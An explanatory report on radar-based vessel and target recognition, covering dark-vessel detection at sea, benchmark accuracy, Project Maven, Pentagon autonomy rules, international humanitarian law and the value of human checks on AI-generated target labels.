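Vantor, a supplier, reports in *Marshall Islands Operation Nightwatch strengthens maritime sovereignty by compressing dark vessel enforcement* that officials in the Marshall Islands went from a coarse satellite image to a sharp one and then to an air patrol within hours. An aircraft's crew can also photograph a vessel and read its name. Fiji Sun reported in *'Dark vessels' spotted during patrol of Fiji Waters* (2026) that in October 2026 a New Zealand patrol plane photographed a vessel in Tongan waters that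 was not transmitting and had a licence discrepancy.

### Innocent reasons for silence

Many crews are not required to broadcast their position over AIS, under rules that vary by country, vessel size and type of work. Others do broadcast, but satellites receive AIS poorly in some coastal waters, and governments can restrict the data from receivers on shore. Paolo and colleagues think this may explain many of the apparently silent cargo ships and tankers in Asia. They describe vessels missing from public AIS data as "not publicly tracked", which is fairer than the usual term, "dark vessel".

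Some of the objects detected without a matching AIS signal aren't ships. Radar puts a moving object in the wrong place, so a car on a coastal motorway can appear more than a kilometre away, sometimes in the water. A very bright ship can also produce a fainter "ghost" a few kilometres off. Paolo's team removed about 1% of detections as misplaced cars and 0.5% as ghosts. Neither has an AIS signal of its own, so any that remain are likely to be flagged.

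The team found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21–30% of other vessels. In many places, a missing broadcast is therefore weak evidence of a crime. If every illegal boat switches off its transponder but 75% of legal boats are silent too, silence multiplies the odds that a boat is illegal by only 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33. If just 5% of legal boats are silent, the factor is 20. An analyst needs to know how many legal boats in an area are usually silent before giving a red mark much weight.

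A "fishing vessel" label needs similar care. The network that assigns it uses the vessel's estimated length and 11 maps of its surroundings, including water depth, temperature and distance from port. It is not given the vessel's radar image. It was 90.5% accurate in tests, but Paolo and colleagues warn that it may mistake pleasure craft for fishing boats near wealthy cities and in Norwegian fjords. Like the networks trained on MSTAR, it relies on the background, though in this case by design, so it is likely to mislabel an unusual vessel in a familiar setting.

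### Which ships the software misses

The main public benchmark is xView3, a competition that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and Global Fishing Watch ran in 2021. Paolo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *xView3-SAR*, describe its 991 Sentinel-1 images and 243,018 labelled objects. The judges scored detection with F1, which combines precision P (the share of marks that are right) and recall R (the share of real objects marked):

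F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The winner's F1 score was 0.77 overall but only 0.53 within 2 km of the shore, where rocks, piers and echoes from land cause errors. An F1 of 0.77 could mean that precision and recall are both 77%, or that precision is 95% and recall 65%. A patrol commander short of fuel would much prefer the second, because fewer trips would be wasted on false detections.

The labels were uncertain because experts had assigned many of them by looking at the same coarse images. Only 20% of the vessel labels had high confidence, which required the experts and Global Fishing Watch's software to agree. A boat that both the experts and the software overlooked doesn't count as a miss.

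For the global map, Paolo's team measured recall on ships that were broadcasting when the satellite passed:

| Length of vessel | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Under 15 m | Most missed |
| 15–20 m | About 60% |
| 25–50 m | About 80% |
| Over 50 m | Over 95% |

The team set its thresholds to reach the 60%. Global Fishing Watch's *Satellite radar imagery and machine learning provide new method to fill gaps* reports that, in an earlier study of longline fishing, radar detected vessels of about 20 m only around 20% of the time. The two studies used different images, so the rate for small boats seems to depend heavily on the radar and the sea. Wood and fibreglass also reflect less radar than metal. If boats that don't broadcast their positions are more often wooden than those that do, even the table's figures are too high for them.

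False alarms are rarer at sea than on land. In quiet waters more than 20 km from shore, the team found at most 5.4 per 10,000 km², or 0.00054 per square kilometre, nearly 200 times fewer than the 0.1 measured for SAIP. The limit counts every detection there without an AIS match as false. At that rate, at most about 2% of all detections worldwide were false. Almost half of all detections had no AIS match, so up to about 4% of the unmatched ones would be false.

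That average doesn't apply to a nearly empty reserve. If a 10,000 km² reserve contains one 30 m trawler, the software would average 0.8 correct marks and up to 5.4 false ones, so as few as 13% of its marks might be right. The team left the first kilometre from shore out of the global map and didn't report precision by vessel length.

Results have improved since then. Skylight's newer network also receives earlier images of the same place, which can show that platforms and islands don't move. Its F1 was 82.7%, against 70.1% for the version entered in xView3. That older version had scored 73.2% in the competition, so the tests evidently differed, and the 82.7% can't be compared directly with the winner's 77%. New wind turbines in the North Sea still caused false detections after the newer network's release.

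Small ships remain harder to detect. *SAR Small Ship Detection Based on Enhanced YOLO Network* (Jia, 2025) reports an average precision of 77.2% on a set of small ships, and 91% and 95% on two other sets. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall, so it isn't comparable with F1. Optical satellite images can supplement radar. Global Fishing Watch says they have tripled its detection capacity and reveal boats that radar missed, especially near the coast, though cloud and darkness limit their use.

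### How many alerts anyone checks

The best figures on how often countries check satellite alerts concern oil slicks. EMSA's CleanSeaNet service searches radar images for dark patches that may be oil, and also detects vessels that may have spilled it. It reported 7,731 possible spills in 2022 and 2023, and member states checked 44% of them, according to Lloyd's List. Portugal received 570 alerts and checked 2%, while Greece checked 32% of its 1,367.

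The checks confirmed pollution in 7% of cases. If that means 7% of all alerts, about 16% of the checked ones were confirmed, but if it means 7% of the checked ones, only about 240 spills were confirmed. Some of the other alerts may also have been real spills, since oil can disperse before anyone arrives. But EMSA's *CleanSeaNet* (2024) data page warns that a detection can be algae or another natural feature, and that some oil discharges are legal.

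No comparable rate for unmatched vessels seems to be public. In February 2026, Senegal, Mauritania, Gambia and Cape Verde sent patrols directly to suspicious targets identified by satellite and data analysis, and boarded eight vessels in two weeks. According to Mwebantu's *Fight against IUU fishing in West Africa*, officials said this raised the success rate and saved fuel, but the report doesn't give the number of leads or the earlier success rate. Satellites could not have detected some of the offences, such as illegal nets and exceeded quotas.

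Boarding a vessel doesn't always turn up an offence either. On a 25-day patrol of the North Pacific in 2026, a US Coast Guard crew made eight boardings and found three potential violations, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG, Canadians, International Partners Conclude Operation North Pacific*. The Coast Guard didn't attribute these boardings to radar satellites, so the figures don't measure the satellites' accuracy. To measure it, an agency would have to record every lead, including those it had no boat to follow up.

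### A patrol lead and a target

A wasted patrol uses fuel and time and may warn the people it was meant to catch. The West African officials said that illegal crews used to alert one another by radio as soon as a patrol boat put to sea. An undetected smuggler delivers the cargo, and the miss may never appear in any record. A wrongly accused crew can lose days of work, or their boat if the authorities seize it. If nobody finds a boat in distress, everyone aboard may die.

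The threshold for acting on a detection depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a fisheries agency considers a missed trawler three times as bad as a wasted trip. Under the rule from the Scud hunt, it should send a boat if the detection has at least a 25% chance of being right. A rescue service that considers a missed boat 200 times as bad as a wasted flight needs only about 0.5%. At the ratio of 20 to 1 used for the Scud hunt, an attack needs about 95%. A detection with a 30% chance of being right would therefore justify the patrol and the rescue flight, but not the attack.

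A single setting can't suit all these users. Beukema and colleagues favour precision over recall in Skylight because its users can't spare the resources to chase vessels that don't exist. That makes sense for fisheries, but a rescue service would want to see the weak detections too. Radar misses most boats under 15 m, so an image with no detections is a poor reason to call off a search.

Patrol boats are also scarce, so a country with two of them can't follow every lead that has a 25% chance of being right. It has to rank the leads, because a boat sent on a wasted trip could have followed a better one.

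The strongest argument for setting a low threshold for patrols is that inspectors can discover a mistake before they detain anyone. They can check the licence, the nets and the catch, whereas a mistaken attack cannot be undone. gCaptain's *Sanctions, Seizures, and the Limits of Maritime Visibility* explains that even a seizure requires much more than a satellite detection. US officials can put a ship on a sanctions list with "reasonable cause to believe", but prosecutors have to show that its operators meant to evade the sanctions.

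### Lockheed Martin's airborne test

On 16 July 2025, Lockheed Martin (2025) announced that it had tested ship recognition software on an airborne radar off the west coast of the United States. The software classified "targets of interest in near real-time" on small, low-power computers, without a ground station. It also redirected the radar in response to what it detected. The company planned more tests that year and intended to use the data for combat drones, among other systems.

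Lockheed Martin did not publish the date of the flight, the number of ships, the range, the accuracy or the false-alarm rate. It claimed only the "potential" for unprecedented accuracy. Calibre Defence's *Lockheed Martin announces revolution in SAR* found the achievement hard to judge from a press release and noted that a French company had reported running neural networks on radar images aboard a satellite in 2023.

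The false-alarm rate matters most, because the company says the software will let forces tell warships from civilian vessels without manual analysis. Suppose 10 of 1,000 ships are warships, and the software correctly classifies 95% of the warships and 95% of the civilian vessels. It would label about 59 ships as warships, and about 50 of those would be civilian.

Redirecting the radar could reduce such errors, since a second image from another angle is far more useful within minutes than two weeks later. But while the radar is imaging a marked ship, it may not be searching elsewhere. SAIP's analysts could look through the rest of the imagery for missed targets, but if the software also controls where the radar points, there may be no image of the missed ship.

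## Targeting since 2017 and the rules on human judgement

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017, put recognition software from commercial AI firms into military use. It is the best-known case of such software helping people choose targets, but most public accounts of it concern drone video, not radar. Many also draw on the work of one journalist, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who wrote a book about the project, so articles that agree with one another may rest on the same interviews.

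### From drone video to a map of targets

By the end of 2017, Maven's team was using software to look for objects in drone footage from Somalia. According to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, the special forces there found it useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help by detecting people and vehicles. During one raid, it detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. More than half of its detections were still wrong. Such errors matter less when a detection only prompts someone to look at the video again than when it is added to a list of targets.

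Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the project, wanted it to do more than mark video. Manson told the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that Cukor pushed for a digital map of the battlefield with AI built in, a decision that was controversial within his team. The result was Maven Smart System. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it with technology companies in a series of exercises.

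The map outlines potential targets in yellow and friendly forces or no-strike zones in blue, according to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*. The system can also send a person's decision to fire directly to a weapon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that users can validate labels produced by other Maven software. The system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, but these descriptions don't specify how many were radars. Unless the display shows where an outline came from, a user can't tell whether it is based on a sharp photograph or a coarse radar image.

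### Sixty per cent and eighty-four per cent

In tests reported in 2024, the Maven software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. No full description of the tests seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell which sensor took the images, how many images there were or how long the analysts had. The corps had helped to develop Maven, and no independent body appears to have checked the figures.

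Even if both figures are right, without false-alarm rates they don't show whether the analysts or Maven better distinguished targets from non-targets. If the analysts had marked 20% of non-targets as targets and Maven only 5% (both rates are invented), the analysts' sensitivity, d', would be 1.84 and Maven's 1.90. Maven would be slightly more sensitive, but would require much stronger evidence before marking something as a target.

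The figures compare analysts against Maven, so they also don't show how well analysts would do with its help. If Maven and an analyst miss targets independently, the two searching separately would find 94% of targets between them (1 − 0.40 × 0.16). But an analyst who examines only what Maven has marked would find 50% (0.60 × 0.84), far fewer than the 84% the same analyst would find alone.

### Snow, wrecks and commercial radar in Ukraine

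Press reports in 2024 also put Maven's accuracy in snow below 30%. No published test seems to support that number, but *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that the algorithms performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Radar researchers have found a similar weakness with unfamiliar scenes and altered vehicles.

In 2021–22 more than 1,500 algorithms were cut to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Training one could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, which makes it hard to prepare quickly for a new season or kind of damage. The review doesn't specify whether any of the remaining algorithms worked on radar images.

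Ukraine had SAR images from a commercial supplier, ICEYE, which announced in August 2022 that a Ukrainian charity had bought the Ukrainian government the use of one of the company's radar satellites. The purchase does not show whether software marked targets in the images or how often a strike followed.

### The assault on Iran

AI systems made it possible for American forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the assault on Iran, according to The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reported that the number of targets Maven could process rose from around 1,000 a day to 5,000 once it included large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

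The increase from 1,000 to 5,000 came from language models, which speed up the staff work around a target. It does not show that the software had become better at recognising a launcher in an image. If anything, faster staff work makes an early mistake more dangerous, because fewer people have time to notice it.

The Wire China reports that every US military command now has Maven Smart System, and nobody seems to dispute that American forces used AI in their targeting. How much of the speed was due to AI is less certain, because the number of aircraft and the planning done beforehand also affect how many targets a force can hit in a day. None of these accounts traces a particular strike, right or wrong, to a label that software had put on an image, so they can't show that recognition software caused or prevented civilian deaths in Iran.

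The US military says commanders always make the final decision. According to GZERO Media, Manson worries that the process behind those decisions has become so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it. Both can be true, because a commander who approves every strike may still lack the time to examine the evidence.

### Software for radar images

The clearest recent example of radar recognition for a national army comes from Germany. SATIM, a company in Kraków, makes software called OREC that detects ships, aircraft and land vehicles in SAR images and assigns them to nearly 300 classes. In a promotional article in the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*, SATIM announced that Rheinmetall, a German arms manufacturer, had signed a contract for its technology in December 2025. The software is to support reconnaissance by the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, which get it through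 Rheinmetall rather than directly from SATIM.

SATIM claims an accuracy of more than 90%. It also says that users have repeatedly verified the software in NATO exercises and in an active conflict, but it doesn't name them or give the results of those tests. As with prediction sets, average accuracy can be high even when accuracy on rare types is poor, and an opponent's newest launcher would probably be a rare type.

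The American company Voyager Technologies advertises radar target recognition with "ultra-low false alarm rates that do not require human adjudication". Its web page, *GEOINT Advanced Sensor Automatic Target Recognition*, gives no false-alarm rate or accuracy figure and describes no test.

The table sets these cases side by side. A dash means that the accounts don't give the detail.

| Case | Was it SAR? | What the operator saw | Who approved the action | Independent check of accuracy |
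|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven in Somalia, from 2017 | No, drone video | Detected people and vehicles | – | None published |
| Maven Smart System, to 2026 | Radar's share unknown | Map with coloured outlines | Commanders, according to the US military | None published |
| Maven algorithms for Ukraine | – | – | – | None published |
| ICEYE satellite for Ukraine, 2022 | Yes | – | – | No accuracy figure |
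| SATIM software for the Bundeswehr | Yes | – | – | Company's own figure only |
| Voyager's software | Yes | Label, with no prior human check | – | No accuracy figure |

Official inquiries have not filled these gaps. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits American agencies for Congress, reported on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from six of the projects said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Officials from four projects said their requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and officials from three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the software continuously once it was in use.

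The GAO's report is a survey-based audit of how the projects are run, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Some of the ten projects were also at an early stage. The answer about monitoring is still worrying, because a recognition system that works in one place can fail in another, and the failure can go unnoticed unless someone is measuring the system's errors.

The US Army is adapting what it calls aided target recognition for drones. ExecutiveGov reports that an operational unit has tried it and that a live flight test in Arizona is planned, but the report does not name the sensor or give any accuracy figures.

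### What the law requires before an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on choosing targets. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct their operations only against military objectives.

Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. "Feasible" is usually taken to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, so a commander whose troops are under fire may have to verify less than one planning a strike for the next day.

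If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. These are only examples, and a fuel truck on a public highway would usually qualify too.

Neither article sets a percentage. When it ratified the Protocol, the United Kingdom declared that the presumption about persons applies only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. Others read the text more strictly. A label with a 70% chance of being right leaves a lot of doubt on either reading, but there is no agreement on whether a 95% chance leaves enough doubt for the presumption to apply.

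The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but both accept the duty to distinguish as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

The duties fall on the people who plan and decide, so a commander can't pass them to a supplier by buying a better classifier. The duty to verify is also separate from the cost rule in the discussion of the Scud hunt. The commander should normally order a second radar pass if one is available and the launcher is not about to fire or leave, even when the first label already exceeds the threshold for a strike. A classifier can at best establish what an object is. Even if it correctly identifies a fuel truck, the radar image may hold no evidence of whether the truck is supplying an army or a town.

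It is harder to say what is "feasible" when an armed force creates its own time pressure. A launcher about to fire leaves little time to check anything. But if staff spend only twenty seconds on each of 500 fixed targets because the queue is long, it would be hard to argue that a longer look was not feasible.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

In January 2023, the U.S. Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, its rule on autonomy in weapons. Weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

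Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, that an operator has selected. If an operator tells a weapon to attack any tank of a given model, and the weapon then finds and attacks such tanks by itself, it counts as autonomous.

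Recognition aids mostly count as semi-autonomous. The definition expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets and cue them to operators, if the operator keeps control of the selection. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, but semi-autonomous ones don't. A drone whose software marks a launcher on the screen and waits for the operator to select it can therefore avoid this review.

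Software outside a weapon may not be covered, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. A program that labels vehicles in images from an unarmed satellite seems exempt, even if a pilot later attacks one of those vehicles. Maven Smart System is harder to classify, since it is a map and a database but can also send a weapon the decision to fire. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat such a chain of software as a weapon system in its own right.

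The directive sets some useful requirements for the systems it does cover. Engineers must test them in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and arrange monitoring so that the systems are retested where necessary when the environment changes. The definition of "failure" includes decoys and faulty interaction between people and machines. The display must be readily understandable to trained operators. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum false-alarm rate, and it does not require that the operator see evidence from a second source. Nor does it specify whether an operator who clicks "yes" on a target proposed by the software has "selected" it.

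Other governments use equally open wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The wording is vague because a missile defence crew and an analyst searching a province need very different amounts of time, and a single number would suit neither. But a rule this flexible is hard to break, so it gives little protection to people harmed by a hurried decision.

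The directive is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No new text seems to have appeared by early December. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to ask the defence secretary how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". The 2023 text is least clear about those recommendations. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

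Congress may write some of the rule into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June 2026 that would require a way for people to supervise and stop these systems, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses. Such records would let investigators find out whether a wrong label had led to a strike, which nobody can do from the public accounts of Maven. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't spell out what human judgement would look like.

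### The UN talks of November 2026

International rules are further off. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. About 100 of the 128 members wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so one state can block a proposal.

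The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument. The group can recommend making the instrument a binding protocol but does not have to. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that draws on several news agencies and newspapers, reports that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate". The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text. One newspaper listed Germany among the countries resisting a new law, but an American broadcaster listed it among those calling for a timetable to agree one.

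Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the outcome of the talks a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Even a strong treaty might do little about recognition aids. The discussions, which have lasted more than ten years, concern weapons that select and attack targets without a person making the final decision, and an army that keeps someone to click "approve" could argue that its system is not covered.

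### Sending labels on without a human check

A reasonable argument supports Voyager's claim that its labels need no human adjudication, though the company offers no evidence. Human checks take time, and people reject some real targets. If the software is very accurate, it makes few false marks for people to catch, so checking can do more harm than good.

Let p be the share of marks that are true. A person who checks them rejects a share f of the false marks and a share t of the true ones. With the costs used for the Scud hunt, the check is worth having when

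(1 − p) × f × C_FA > p × t × C_miss

Suppose a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a miss, and the person checking the marks catches half of the false ones. If 90% of the marks are true, the check is worthwhile however many real targets the person rejects. At 99%, it is worthwhile only if they reject fewer than about 10% of real targets. At 99.9%, the limit is about 1%, which tired analysts could easily exceed.

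Armed forces already accept this reasoning in one setting. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised autonomous weapons from senior review when they defend ships and bases against sudden mass attacks and engage only objects, not people. An incoming missile leaves seconds to react, and very few civilian objects behave like one. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) raises the same point about air combat, where faster machines may one day make waiting for a pilot untenable.

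Ground targets in a radar image are a much worse fit. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of marks are correct, a tester would need 299 correct marks in a row, or about 3,000 to show 99.9%. The marks would have to come from the terrain, season and mix of vehicles for which the software was intended. Nobody has published a result of that kind for SAR, and the Air Force's 2021 test showed how far accuracy can fall when conditions change.

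Removing the analyst also removes the only independent evidence, unless the software combines several sensors that fail in different ways. It weakens the power to refuse, too. According to Voyager's page, the output goes "directly to operators", so a person may still decide whether to shoot. But an operator who receives only the words "missile launcher" and a position, without an image or a second source, has no grounds to doubt the label.

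### Leaving the decision to a person

The case for having software flag possible targets and a person decide is that the person can use evidence the classifier doesn't have. An analyst may know that a convoy left a refinery that morning, or that the army in question never parks launchers in the open. The SAIP designers showed whole scenes for this reason. The legal argument is that someone has to carry out the duties in Article 57, and a person who has looked at the evidence can explain the decision afterwards.

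How much the person adds depends on what they look at. The Israeli specialists had a d' of roughly 1.15 without marks. An analyst at that level who sets an even criterion would accept about 72% of true marks and 28% of false ones. If half of the software's marks are true, about 72% of the marks the analyst accepts will be true. This improves on the software's 50% but is far below the 95% needed for a strike when a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss. Of the marks that passed three such independent checks, 94% would be true.

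The three people's judgements wouldn't be independent if they all looked at the same radar image, because a truck that looks like a launcher to one of them will probably look like one to the others. To get most of the benefit of independent judgement, the analyst needs a view from another angle, a photograph or an intercepted signal. Requiring a person to decide is therefore a much stronger safeguard in an organisation that can supply those things than in one that only shows the analyst the image the software used.

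The person checking the system's output also needs time and permission to say "not sure". SAIP's analysts had two minutes per scene and could ask for a sharper image. Maven's users can validate labels, but the published descriptions don't cover how long they have to do so or what happens if they reject many targets. A junior analyst whose commander expects a full list by morning may be reluctant to question a label even if the software allows it.

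By these tests, leaving the decision to a person is the best arrangement for ground targets, provided that the person has another source of information and can delay the process. Without these conditions, the person contributes much less, even though the arrangement is formally the same.

### When nobody has time to check

Critics of human approval argue that a hasty approval can be worse than no safeguard, because others believe someone has checked the target. At 5,000 targets a day, a new one comes up about every 17 seconds. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes a goal of 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Even a team of 20 working in parallel would have only 72 seconds for each target.

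These averages need some care, because a system's capacity is different from the number of strikes, and some targets may have been studied for weeks before they entered the queue. Seven people working at once could give each of the 5,000 targets two minutes, the same time SAIP's analysts had for a scene. Seventeen seconds is also long enough to look at a small picture. The volunteers in the 1997 launcher experiment took about five seconds per image, though they were wrong a fifth of the time. But 17 seconds is too short to order another image and wait for it.

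The strongest part of the criticism is that a human check can make everyone else less careful. Suppose half of the software's marks are true, and a hurried checker approves 98% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. About 52% of the approved marks will be true. A commander who trusts the checker to raise that share to 95% will order strikes that their own standard forbids. The software's developers may also accept more false alarms because they expect a person to catch them. Automation bias makes these errors more likely, because people check less carefully when a machine has already given an answer.

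If a strike goes wrong, the person who clicked may be blamed, even though the people who set the pace had more influence over the result.

But the same example shows that even a weak check has some value. Given 100 marks, 50 of them false, the hurried checker stops five wrong strikes and wrongly rejects one real launcher, so removing the person would make things worse. The critics are right that such a check can't justify a lower standard of evidence or a faster queue, and that an armed force shouldn't count it as verification under Article 57.

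An armed force could test how well its human checks work by adding known false marks to the queue during exercises run at wartime speed and counting how many of them operators reject. It could also record how often operators reject real recommendations and what later evidence showed about the objects. Maven's display lets people overrule a label, but there seem to be no public figures on how often they do so or how often they were right.
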